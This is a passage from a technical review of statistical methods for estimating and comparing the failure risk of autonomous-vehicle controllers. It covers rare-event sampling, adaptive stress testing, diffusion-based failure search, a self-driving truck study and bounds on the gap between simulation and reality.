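Snyder, Badithela and colleagues tested N-SCORE on robot manipulation, not driving, and found that it needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed sample size. Scoring partial progress distinguished policies faster than recording only success or failure. N-SCORE compares means, so it does not directly compare VaR or CVaR. Engineers could make it sensitive to severe failures by scoring each run on how far the car exceeded its limit and giving compliant runs a zero.

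### A procedure for comparing controllers

These results suggest the following procedure:

1. Run a small pilot to choose the specifications, risk measure, level β, cost ceiling and smallest difference that matters. Then discard the pilot runs.
2. Choose starting positions and disturbances that match the intended use, and report results separately for unusual starts.
3. Give all controllers the same random seeds, and repeat some runs to check how reproducible they are.
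4. Compare failure probabilities first, using an interval or test for the difference. Use a tail measure to separate controllers that fail about equally often.
5. Correct for every comparison, and use a sequential test if anyone will look at the results before the last run.
6. Call one controller better only if the interval for the difference excludes zero, and call two equivalent only if the interval lies within the tolerance. Otherwise, report that the comparison is undecided.
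7. Repeat the comparison on many roads, and with several trained networks per method if the claim is about the method. Treat each road or network, not each run, as one independent observation.

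## Estimating failures too rare to appear in ordinary simulation

If a controller fails once in a million drives, a few thousand simulated drives will almost certainly contain no failure. Engineers can search for such failures or estimate their probability. A search produces examples to study and fix, but even hundreds of collisions found this way may give no information about how probable a collision is.

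### What runs without a failure establish

After n independent runs without a failure, the first section's upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n at 95% confidence, since ln 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule for n above 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a disaster in a given procedure.

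By this rule, showing that a controller fails at most once in a million drives takes three million simulated drives without a failure, or 5.7 years on one computer at one minute per drive. A controller that fails exactly once in a million drives has only a 5% chance of passing this test. For an 80% chance, a controller must fail about 13 times less often.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same arithmetic to deaths on US roads, using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

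Current death rates give similar distances. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), from the US road safety agency, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which requires 272 million miles. FOX 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports the agency's newest national rate, 1.02, which requires 294 million. That rate covers only January to June, when deaths per mile are usually lower than in the rest of the year.

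These distances are minimums because they assume that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet whose true death rate is 20% below that of human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer, which would take the same 100 cars about 500 years. The death rate of human drivers would also change during that time. According to NHTSA, the US death rate fell from 1.38 in 2021 to 1.10 in 2025, a drop that is also 20%.

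More common events need less driving. For reported injuries, which occurred at 77 per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. (A later section covers the distances that robotaxi fleets have actually driven.)

### Importance sampling

Nearly all runs in ordinary simulation are uneventful. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and gives each resulting failure a smaller weight to compensate.

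Let x stand for everything random in a run, such as sensor errors and the behaviour of other drivers, and let p(x) be its probability in normal driving. Engineers draw N runs from a different distribution q(x), called the proposal, and estimate the failure probability as

P̂ = (1/N) · Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. If the proposal makes a condition 100 times too common, each failure in that condition counts as a hundredth of a failure. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) explains that ordinary simulation gives highly variable estimates of rare events, and that a proposal concentrated on the failures can reduce this variation with far fewer runs.

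For example, suppose that another car cuts in at close range in one drive in 10,000, and that the controller fails in 1% of those drives and in no others. Its failure probability is one in a million. The engineers simulate 10,000 drives and put a close cut-in into half of them, which produces about 50 failures. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

50 · 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.000001

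with a standard error of about 14%. Ordinary simulation would need 50 million runs to produce 50 failures.

The difficulty is choosing the proposal. *An Accelerated Testing Approach for Automated Vehicles with Background Traffic* (2017) fits a Gaussian mixture (a sum of bell curves) to traffic variables and derives the proposal from it. The cross-entropy method learns a proposal by repeatedly simulating runs, keeping those closest to failure, and fitting a simple distribution to them, from which it draws the next runs.

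In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to whole traffic scenes. They build a simulation of normal traffic from recorded driving, make safety-critical events more frequent in it, and then use the importance weights to estimate the crash rate in normal traffic.

### When the proposal misses a type of failure

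Suppose the controller in the example also fails in 20% of drives with extreme sun glare, which occurs in one drive in 100,000. This raises its true failure probability to three in a million. The engineers do not know about the glare, so the 5,000 runs without a cut-in contain only the usual mix of conditions.

In about 99% of such campaigns, no glare failure appears. The estimate stays near one in a million, with the same 14% standard error, and the data contain no sign that this is only a third of the true probability. In the other 1%, a single glare failure with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 200 in a million. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible campaigns is correct, but almost no individual campaign gives an estimate close to the true probability.

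By the 3/n rule, 5,000 failure-free runs in drives without a close cut-in show only that the failure probability in such drives is below 0.06%, or 600 in a million. If the proposal left out glare altogether, even an unlimited number of runs would give an estimate of one in a million.

Learned proposals have this problem in practice. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares failures from the cross-entropy method with those from ordinary simulation. In one driving scenario, the cross-entropy method produced too few failures of two kinds and far too many of a third, rare kind. A proposal that concentrates on extreme scenes may also miss ordinary crashes. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes involved neither unusual road conditions nor dangerous behaviour beforehand.

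Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, warn that estimates from learned proposal distributions can have unlimited error. They add that importance sampling works better for failures caused by one momentary error than for those caused by many small errors accumulating, as often happens in driving. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose error bound holds with a stated confidence after a finite number of runs.

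### Subset simulation

Subset simulation breaks a rare failure into a series of milder events, each fairly common once the previous one has happened. Let ρ be the robustness value of a run, and let γ₁ > γ₂ > … be thresholds that fall to zero. Then

P(ρ < 0) = P(ρ < γ₁) · P(ρ < γ₂ | ρ < γ₁) · … · P(ρ < 0 | ρ < γ_(M−1))

where the vertical bar means "given that" and M is the number of factors. For a lane-keeping car, the first event might be coming within 1 m of the lane limit, the second coming within 70 cm, and the last crossing it. If there are six factors of 10% each, the failure probability is one in a million.

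With 1,000 runs at each level, this takes about 5,500 runs in total, because the 100 runs that pass each threshold carry over to the next level. If all the runs were independent, the standard error would be about 23%, and ordinary simulation would need over 18 million runs to match that. In practice the runs share parts of their history, so the error is larger.

Subset simulation needs new runs whose robustness values are already below the current threshold. It usually generates them by making small random changes to a whole scenario and keeping a change only if the run stays below the threshold. Innes and Ramamoorthy use a closely related technique, adaptive multilevel splitting, which discards the safest runs at each level. To replace each one, they copy a randomly chosen surviving run up to the moment when its robustness value first fell below the threshold, then simulate the rest with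 fresh noise.

Innes and Ramamoorthy tested their method on a motorway lane change in which perception errors were the only source of randomness. It gave better estimates than ordinary simulation and importance sampling, with fewer runs. Unlike estimates from a learned proposal, its estimates also converge to the correct probability as the number of runs grows.

With a limited number of runs, multilevel splitting can still miss failures that do not develop from milder events. Suppose most cars that approach the lane limit drift there gradually, but a very rare sensor fault makes a car swerve from the middle of its lane. After the first few levels, nearly all the surviving runs involve drifting cars. If the sensor fault never occurs in the sample, the estimate omits the failures it causes, and nothing in the result shows that they are missing.

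### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a method of searching for the most likely path to a failure (Lee, 2018). Lee's *Adaptive Stress Testing* demonstrated it on an aircraft collision avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars.

Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary while the controller stays fixed. At every time step, the adversary chooses a disturbance a, such as an error in the measured position of another car, and receives a reward of log p(a), which penalizes likely disturbances less than unlikely ones. If the run ends without a collision, the adversary also receives a large penalty, which grows with the smallest distance between the vehicles. When the disturbances are independent, the log p(a) terms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so the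 adversary maximizes its total reward by finding the most likely sequence that causes a collision.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation σ, and a collision requires four errors that add up to 4σ. Compared with four errors of zero, one error of 4σ and three of zero lower the log-probability by 8, while four errors of σ lower it by only 2. The second sequence is about 400 times as likely as the first, so a well-trained adversary selects it.

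Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that AST tends to find collisions that no driver could avoid, and to find the same type repeatedly. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a wider range of failures. Li, Sifakis and colleagues make a similar criticism of critical-scenario tests in general. They argue that even the hardest test should leave the vehicle at least one manoeuvre it can perform, since otherwise engineers may reject a good controller.

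Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, aim for variety with a method called DiFS. It uses a diffusion model, a type of neural network that generates data by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. The model generates sequences of disturbances for a requested robustness value. The procedure has four steps:

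1. Draw disturbance sequences from p(x), simulate them and record their robustness values.
2. Lower the threshold so that only the least safe share of the new runs, for example half, falls below it.
3. Train the diffusion model on all the sequences so far that fall below the threshold.
4. Generate new sequences with requested robustness values between the threshold and failure, simulate them, and repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches failure.

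The aim is to generate failures in proportion to how often they occur:

p*(x | failure) ∝ I(x) · p(x)

A good DiFS model therefore shows which failures are common among all failures. Turning the right-hand side into a probability distribution requires dividing it by its total, which is the failure probability. DiFS does not need to calculate this total, so it does not provide the failure probability.

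Delecki and colleagues tested DiFS on five problems, including a car crossing an intersection, and found that it represented the range of failures better than AST and the cross-entropy method. They also ran ordinary simulation to get failures for comparison. The intersection problem, with a failure probability of about two in 10,000, took six million runs over 4.2 days. A simulated lunar lander, with a failure probability of about one in 1.8 million, took two billion runs and 520 days of computing.

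Most research on testing end-to-end driving systems is about searching for critical scenarios. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) selected 17 papers that address two questions from practitioners at a car company, one about test methods and one about how to argue that testing is complete. Sixteen of the papers are mainly about generating critical scenarios, and only one addresses completeness.

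### The commercial truck study

Warner, Eddy and colleagues were the first to apply AST and DiFS to a commercial self-driving truck system, in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (July 2026). Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company, supported the work, and three of its employees are co-authors. The planner they tested follows a hierarchy of rules and refines its path with numerical optimisation, so it is not a single neural network. AST and DiFS treat the planner as a black box, so they would work the same way on a neural network.

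In the main scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a motorway. At each time step, the researchers added an error to the vehicle's position as perceived by the truck. The errors are normally distributed, and their spread grows with the distance between the two vehicles. At 50 m, the standard deviation along the road is 2 m.

| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors |
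|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | – | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| AST | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| DiFS | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Ordinary simulation took 26 hours and found no collisions. For comparison, a simple textbook driver model crashed in 40.1% of ordinary runs. AST and DiFS both found collisions in fewer runs, even counting training runs, although AST needed further runs to tune its settings. When the researchers moved the cut-in 5 m closer or farther, the trained AST adversary caused a collision in all 200 runs.

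The 94.6% measures how well the adversary learned to cause collisions, and the 3.1% is the share of collisions among runs that DiFS had selected for danger. None of these percentages is the truck's failure probability. Warner and colleagues call both methods importance sampling but report no weighted estimate. Only the ordinary simulation results give a bound on the truck's collision probability, which by the 3/n rule is below 0.15% with 95% confidence in this scenario with this noise.

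The natural log-probability of the typical AST collision is almost 1,400 lower than that of the typical DiFS collision. Runs of different lengths are not strictly comparable, but a gap this large means that the typical AST collision is vastly less likely. Warner and colleagues found that the DiFS error sequences were about as likely as those in ordinary simulation. The DiFS collisions are therefore more useful for judging what might happen under the assumed noise.

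Of the nine DiFS collisions, Warner and colleagues class four as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than its physical limit of 7 m/s², and they attribute the other five to the planner. This may attribute too few collisions to the planner. On average, the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. Unless the other vehicle had only just entered the lane, braking shortly before that point could still have stopped the truck in time.

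To diagnose the failures, the researchers applied principal component analysis (PCA) to 300 collisions found by AST. PCA finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a data set. The researchers grouped these patterns into three clusters and converted each back into a sequence of position errors, which they call an "eigenfailure". Adding these sequences to the simulation reproduced collisions in every scenario they tried. The largest values in the patterns fell just before impact, which suggests that the truck is most sensitive to errors then.

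The sideways errors were similar across collisions, while the errors along the road varied more. Warner and colleagues conclude that errors along the road have the greater effect. The opposite is equally possible, because an error that every collision requires would vary little between collisions. Rerunning the scenarios with only one kind of error would show which has the greater effect. The reconstructed sequences also contain a rightward shift that the collisions did not need, which the researchers attribute to the way AST maximizes its reward.

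### Error in the scenario distribution

A failure probability depends on the distribution p(x) of driving conditions. Liu and colleagues define the crash rate as an average over simulated traffic that matches recorded driving on the roads and in the conditions for which the vehicle is designed. Their estimate is unbiased relative to that simulated traffic. If the simulation makes hard cut-ins too rare, every weight has the same error, because it is calculated from p(x).

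A probability model fitted to driving records is likely to be least accurate where records are few. Suppose engineers have records of 10,000 cut-ins, none with a gap of less than 5 m, and a controller that always crashes below that distance. A Gaussian mixture fitted to the records might give such gaps a probability of one in ten million, because bell curves fall off very quickly beyond the data. But by the 3/n rule, the records rule out only probabilities above 0.03%. The true crash probability per cut-in could be 3,000 times the estimate, and no number of simulated runs sampled from the mixture would reveal the error.

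Warner and colleagues treat their noise as an upper limit rather than fitting it to a real sensor, and argue that the truck should be at least as safe with any sensor that stays within that limit. This assumes that smaller errors are never more dangerous than larger ones, which is plausible but unproven for a complicated planner. Their model also draws a fresh error at each time step, which makes a lasting error in one direction extremely unlikely. A badly calibrated sensor could produce such an error, and the AST collisions depended on a lasting shift to the left.

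Innes and Ramamoorthy instead trained an error model on real sensor data. The errors it generates depend on circumstances such as distance and whether another object blocks the view. This is more realistic, but the model is least reliable in situations that the sensor data rarely include.

With importance sampling, engineers can check how much the result depends on p(x) by changing the weights, without running new simulations. In the cut-in example, if close cut-ins occur in one drive in 2,000 instead of one in 10,000, the same 50 failures give an estimate of five in a million. Engineers can therefore report estimates for a range of plausible cut-in frequencies.

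### Comparing controllers that fail in different conditions

Suppose controller A fails in 1% of close cut-ins, controller B fails in 20% of drives with extreme glare, and neither fails otherwise. At the original frequencies, A fails in one drive per million and B in two. If engineers test both with the proposal they developed for A, they will see about 50 failures for A and almost certainly none for B, so B will look safer. Replaying A's recorded failures with B in control has the same flaw.

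To compare two controllers more fairly, engineers first search for each one's failures, using the same number of runs for both. Lee describes a version of AST that looks for scenarios in which one system fails and the other does not, and engineers can run it again with the systems swapped. They then combine the results into one proposal distribution and test both controllers on the same samples from it.

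For example, testers could simulate 30,000 drives, a third with close cut-ins, a third with extreme glare and a third in the usual mix of conditions. Controller A would fail about 100 times, in the cut-in drives, and controller B about 2,000 times, in the glare drives. To correct for oversampling these conditions, they would weight each cut-in failure by 0.0003 and each glare failure by 0.00003. Dividing the weighted totals by 30,000 gives the correct failure rates, one in a million drives for A and two in a million for B. Without the weights, B would look 20 times as dangerous as A instead of twice. The 10,000 ordinary drives can only show that each controller's other failures occur in fewer than about 300 in a million drives, so the ranking covers only the types of failure that the searches found.

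A controller can also affect how often it encounters danger. Liu and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that stays in another driver's blind spot, which makes a cut-in more likely. If engineers insert cut-ins at a fixed rate, the risk estimate won't reflect this benefit of avoiding blind spots. Engineers can correct this by simulating traffic that responds to the vehicle and applying the weights to the other drivers' actions.

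Even then, the ranking may depend on the traffic data. A is safer than B only if close cut-ins are less than 20 times as common as extreme glare, and the example assumes they are ten times as common. In 100,000 recorded drives, engineers would expect ten close cut-ins and one drive with extreme glare, which is too few to show whether the true ratio is above or below 20. To settle the ranking, they would need more records of real traffic rather than more simulation.

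## Whether a risk estimate holds outside the simulator

A risk estimated from simulated runs applies to the simulator. It also bounds the risk on another system, such as a more detailed simulator or a real car, if the two systems' trajectories stay close. In the main published test, on a small racing car, the trajectories did not stay close enough. The controller with the lowest value-at-risk on an ideal sensor model had the highest value-at-risk on a model learned from real data. Newer methods use other measures of closeness, but all of them need either real drives or an assumption about how inaccurate the simulator is.

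### The risk verification gap

Let C be the cost of a run on the system where engineers tested the controller, and C′ the cost of a run on another system. Cleaveland and colleagues call the increase in risk, R(C′) − R(C), the risk verification gap.

To bound it, pair each run on the tested system with a run on the other system that has the same starting state and the same random draws. Suppose that the two states in a pair are never more than Δ apart at any moment. The robustness values of the two runs then differ by at most Δ, as explained earlier, so C′ is at most C + Δ in every pair. Therefore

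R(C′) ≤ R(C + Δ) = R(C) + Δ

The inequality requires a monotone risk measure and the equality requires a translation-invariant one. The mean, VaR and CVaR have both properties, so the bound applies to them. It does not apply to failure probability, which could rise from 0% to 100% if every run passes with a margin of 5 cm and Δ is 10 cm.

The same argument with the systems swapped gives R(C) ≤ R(C′) + Δ. Now suppose controller 1 has a lower risk than controller 2 on the tested system, by at least 2Δ. Then

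R(C₁′) ≤ R(C₁) + Δ ≤ R(C₂) − Δ ≤ R(C₂′)

and controller 1 is also at least as good on the other system. With a Δ of 5 cm, VaRs of −30 cm and −15 cm are far enough apart to guarantee the ranking. VaRs of −30 cm and −22 cm are not, although the ranking may still hold.

### Three ways to find Δ

Engineers can calculate Δ from Lipschitz constants, which limit how much each part of the loop can amplify a difference. Cleaveland and colleagues derive the recursion

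Δ(t+1) = L_x·Δ(t) + L_c·L_u·(L_g·Δ(t) + L_w·w*) + L_v·v*

with Δ(0) = 0. The constants L_x, L_c and L_v limit how strongly the next state depends on the current state, the command and outside disturbances. L_u is the Lipschitz constant of the network, and L_g and L_w limit how strongly the measurement depends on the state and the sensor noise. The largest possible differences between the two systems' sensor noise and disturbances are w* and v*.

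For example, take a car whose offset from its path changes by 1 cm per step for each degree of steering. The controller steers back by 10 degrees per metre of measured offset, and the sensor error is at most 2 cm in either direction, so w* is 4 cm. With no other disturbances, the recursion becomes

Δ(t+1) = 1.1·Δ(t) + 0.4 cm

| Steps | Time at ten steps per second | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 s | 6 cm |
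| 30 | 3 s | 66 cm |
| 50 | 5 s | 4.7 m |
| 70 | 7 s | 32 m |

In reality, the two cars never get more than 4 cm apart. Each controller steers back towards the path, so a difference between the cars shrinks by a tenth at each step instead of growing by a tenth. The recursion doesn't account for this because a Lipschitz constant limits the size of the controller's reaction but not its direction.

Incremental input-to-state stability avoids this problem. A closed loop has this property if any two of its runs stay within a distance that depends only on how much their disturbances differ, and not on time. The loop in the example has it, with a distance of 4 cm. Every stable linear system has it too, but a loop with a neural network needs a proof. Cleaveland and colleagues do not give one for their vehicles.

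Both calculations assume that the two systems have the same equations and differ only in their noise and disturbances. If a shiny wall can change a LiDAR reading by several metres, w* is several metres. If the equations leave out tyre slip, v* has to be large enough to cover it, a difficulty that formal proofs also face.

The remaining option is to run both systems in pairs and record the largest separation in each pair, Γ. The theorem mentioned earlier, for monotone and subadditive risk measures, then gives

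R(C′) ≤ R(C) + R(Γ)

This bound is usually tighter because it does not assume that every pair of runs differs as much as the worst pair. Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks. Engineers may not be able to repeat the simulator's random draws on a real car, and if they have runs of the second system, they can estimate its risk directly. Using pairs still saves some work when there are many specifications, because Γ does not depend on the specification.

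### Six racing-car controllers and three LiDAR models

Cleaveland and colleagues trained six networks to steer the F1/10 car through a right-hand turn, using the same two reinforcement learning algorithms as the 2019 study. They tested each network with three models of its 21 LiDAR rays:

- The ideal model returns the true distances with a little noise. All six networks trained on it.
- The dropped-ray model picks five rays at random at the start of each run and makes them fail for the whole run.
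- The learned model is a GAN trained on scans from the real car in the 2019 hallway.

They simulated 50,000 runs for each combination of network and model. The specification required a minimum distance from the walls. The table lists the 95% confidence upper bounds on risk at β = 0.9, in centimetres.

| Controller | VaR, ideal | VaR, dropped rays | VaR, learned | CVaR, ideal | CVaR, dropped rays | CVaR, learned |
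|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.1 | 11.1 | 12.2 | −8.0 | 15.2 | 16.7 |
| 2 | −5.9 | 8.4 | 8.5 | −4.4 | 12.6 | 12.1 |
| 3 | −3.7 | 16.5 | 11.9 | −3.0 | 20.1 | 18.4 |
| 4 | −9.1 | 2.6 | 10.6 | −7.9 | 10.6 | 15.2 |
| 5 | −6.7 | 4.1 | 8.0 | −5.6 | 9.5 | 10.6 |
| 6 | −5.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 | −4.4 | 7.8 | 10.3 |

All six controllers look safe on the ideal model, where every value is negative. On the other two models, every value is positive, which, given the statistical margin, means that more than 8% of each controller's runs came too close to a wall.

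The ideal model was also a poor guide to which controller to choose. Controller 1 had the lowest VaR on the ideal model, by a fraction of a millimetre, but the highest on the learned model. Controller 6 had the fifth-lowest VaR on the ideal model and the lowest on the learned one. The rank correlation between the two sets of VaRs is −0.37, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order.

The dropped-ray model was much more useful for predicting the controllers' ranking than an accurate model without the fault, even though its dropped rays stay out for the whole run, while real rays fail and recover. Its rank correlation with the learned model is 0.6 for VaR and 0.94 for CVaR, but six controllers are too few to measure a correlation precisely.

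The learned model only approximates the hallway, so Cleaveland and colleagues checked it by comparing the steering commands that each network gave on modelled and real scans. They used the Wasserstein distance, the average amount one would have to shift the commands to turn one distribution into the other. The distance was 0.9 to 2.4 for the learned model, 2.0 to 7.6 for the ideal model and 2.0 to 7.9 for the dropped-ray model. The learned model was the closest for all six networks, although controller 5 still steered quite differently on real scans. The comparison covers only the first three seconds of each real run, before the turn, when the car's position was roughly known.

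### Testing the theorems on these results

Cleaveland and colleagues compared the dropped-ray and learned models using 5,000 pairs per controller. The largest separation in any pair was between 2.6 and 2.9 m, depending on the controller. The ranking guarantee therefore applies only when two controllers' risks differ by more than 5 m. On the dropped-ray model, the controllers' VaRs differ by at most 14 cm, so the guarantee does not apply to any two of them.

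The bounds on the risks themselves are also too loose to be useful. Adding Δ to the dropped-ray VaRs gives bounds of 2.7 to 3.0 m for the learned model, compared with estimated VaRs of 5 to 12 cm. If a run ends when the car hits a wall, the cost cannot exceed the required clearance, so a bound of nearly 3 m is informative only if the required clearance is larger than that. The 2019 proofs used a clearance of 0.3 m.

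Δ is so large partly because it counts separation in every direction. At 2.4 m/s, two cars that follow the same path half a second apart are 1.2 m from each other, although both keep the same distance from the walls. Comparing the costs within each pair would avoid this, but engineers would have to repeat the comparison for each specification.

Pairs outside the sample could be farther apart than the worst of the 5,000, but with 95% confidence, at most 0.06% of them are. Engineers can allow for this in VaR by using the first system's VaR at level 0.9006 instead of 0.9. CVaR has no similar correction unless they can bound how far apart those rare pairs get.

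The bound that uses R(Γ) is tighter, at 0.8 to 2.0 m for VaR and 1.6 to 2.5 m for CVaR. The VaR bound is not guaranteed to hold, because VaR is not subadditive. Cleaveland and colleagues point out that controllers 5 and 6, the best two on the learned model, are also the best two by this bound. But the calculation already uses runs on the learned model, so this is not a prediction from the dropped-ray model alone.

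A better estimate of Δ would not have justified the ranking from the ideal model. Between the ideal and learned models, the VaR rose by 10 cm for controller 6 and 21 cm for controller 1. Since the rise cannot exceed Δ, the true Δ must be at least about that large. The ranking rule would then need VaR differences of 20 cm or more, but on the ideal model they are at most 5.4 cm. Cleaveland and colleagues suggest that the controller with the lowest risk on the tested system is likely to do best on the real one, and say that their experiments confirm this. The results for the ideal LiDAR model contradict it, and they themselves note that its ranking has little in common with the other two.

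### An underwater vehicle

Rankings agreed better in Cleaveland and colleagues' other experiment, in which four networks steered an underwater vehicle along a pipeline. Whenever the vehicle left a given range of distances from the pipe, it had to return within a time limit. The researchers ran each network 5,000 times on a simplified, partly linear model and 300 times on a detailed physics simulator.

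The CVaR ranking was the same on both systems. In the VaR ranking, only the best two controllers swapped places, and they were nearly tied on the simplified model. The theorem does not explain this agreement, because the largest separations were 21 to 41 m while the VaRs on the simplified model differed by at most 8 m. Risk could also rise despite a good ranking, as one controller's CVaR went from −5.3 m, which is safe, to 8.8 m.

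Part of that increase may come from the smaller sample, since a CVaR bound from 300 runs is looser than one from 5,000. The VaR figures for the physics simulator are also doubtful as upper bounds, because Cleaveland and colleagues' formula has no finite value at β = 0.9 with 300 runs. They must have calculated these figures another way.

### Guarantees when the distribution changes

The theorems above compare individual runs, whereas other methods compare the distribution of runs in the simulator with the distribution on the road. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, assume that the two distributions are at most ε apart by a chosen statistical measure. One such measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability in the simulator and its probability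 on the road.

If the total variation distance is at most ε, a failure probability of p in the simulator is at most p + ε on the road. The coverage of a conformal prediction bound also drops by at most ε. If engineers want a bound that holds for 95% of real drives and ε is 4%, they can calibrate it to hold for 99% of simulated drives, which takes at least 99 runs instead of the 19 needed for 95%. If ε is 5% or more, no finite bound is possible.

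Finding ε is difficult. Lindemann and colleagues say in their survey that engineers can estimate it from data. Zhao and colleagues say that it is often not known exactly in advance, and they treat it as a setting that makes the method more or less cautious. For rare failures, ε has to be tiny. For example, to claim that a car fails at most once in a million drives, engineers would need an ε below one in a million. Checking that even one kind of failure the simulator never produces is that rare would take about three million real drives.

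Total variation distance and Δ are sensitive to different errors. If every real run is 1 mm to the left of its simulated counterpart, Δ is only 1 mm, but the total variation distance can be as high as 100% because the exact trajectories never coincide. If 1% of real runs include a reflection that sends the car 3 m off course and the rest match the simulation perfectly, the total variation distance is at most 1%, but Δ is 3 m.

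The Wasserstein distance is small in both cases, at 1 mm in the first and at most 3 cm in the second. For a robustness-based cost, a distance of 3 cm between trajectories means that the mean can rise by at most 3 cm, but the CVaR at 0.95 can rise by up to 60 cm, because the whole difference may fall in the worst 5% of runs. Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, use this distance to bound how much performance a learned controller loses outside its training environment. The bound depends on how strongly the closed loop amplifies disturbances. They can compute it efficiently for linear systems that do not change over time, but a loop with a neural network is usually not linear.

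Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, assumes only that the mean and covariance of the uncertain inputs are known, and bounds the CVaR for every distribution that has them. For a single cost with mean m and standard deviation s, the worst possible CVaR is

m + s · √( β / (1 − β) )

At β = 0.95, this is 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.1 for a bell curve. The extra margin protects against an unexpectedly heavy tail, but not against a wrong mean or standard deviation.

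If the simulator models each condition accurately but produces the conditions in the wrong proportions, engineers can reweight the runs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, estimate how much more or less likely each calibration trajectory is in deployment than in the calibration data, and use that ratio to weight it in conformal prediction, much as importance sampling weights failures. Reweighting does not help if the simulator models a condition inaccurately, for example with unrealistic sun glare.

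### Bounding the simulator's error directly

In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) measure the error of a simple model separately for each state and command. They run a detailed simulator many times from a grid of states, compare its average next state with the model's prediction, and fit a function that bounds the difference everywhere. They then design a controller for the simple model, treating this difference as a disturbance.

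They include randomness because an earlier method assumed that the simulator always gives the same result. When they tested a controller from that method on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, the robot collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting state. Their new function bounds the error in the average next state, so an individual run can still deviate by more. The reference is also a simulator rather than a physical robot, and they assume it closely approximates reality.

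*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) presents a driving controller trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, and bounds how much expected reward it can lose when driving a real vehicle on the road. The loss comes from errors in labelling the camera image, errors in following the commanded motion, and the total variation distance between simulated and real observations. Engineers can work on each source separately. But the bound applies to average reward, so it does not limit the risk in the worst drives.

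*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) uses statistical verification to find the region in which a controller is safe. This region was 6 times as large as a mathematically certified one for a pole on a cart and 224 times as large for a quadrotor, but it carries only a statistical guarantee. In physical experiments, the paper's controllers did better than established ones, even after severe changes to the dynamics. This is evidence that the controllers transfer well to hardware, but the guarantee still applies only in simulation.

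### Comparing simulated and real drives

A simulator can overestimate or underestimate risk. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares tests of a small car driving around obstacles on an indoor track with the same tests in a simulated copy. The tests used two driving systems, a network that steers from camera images and a modular system that finds obstacles with LiDAR. The paper also covers mixed reality, in which a real car drives while the computer adds virtual objects to its real sensor data.

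| Test | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality | Failures in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular system, difficult obstacles | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, difficult obstacles | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The samples are small, and only the second row clearly shows a difference between simulation and reality (p = 0.008) by Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely such a difference is by chance. The p-values for the other two rows are 0.08 and 0.10. Even so, mixed reality agreed with reality in all three rows, which suggests that simulated sensor data caused most of the errors. When the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs in both simulation and reality. The simulated car's motion was also inaccurate, with left turns 45% too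 tight, but this mattered less.

More simulated runs cannot correct errors caused by differences between simulation and reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in a review of 235 studies that measure or reduce those differences. Only 34 of the studies report safety outcomes such as collisions, while 107 compare sensor data or perception. More realistic images may not change the car's behaviour, and a small timing error may turn a near miss into a crash. The review therefore recommends running the same tests in simulation and reality, and reporting separately how often the car passes only in simulation and how often only in reality.

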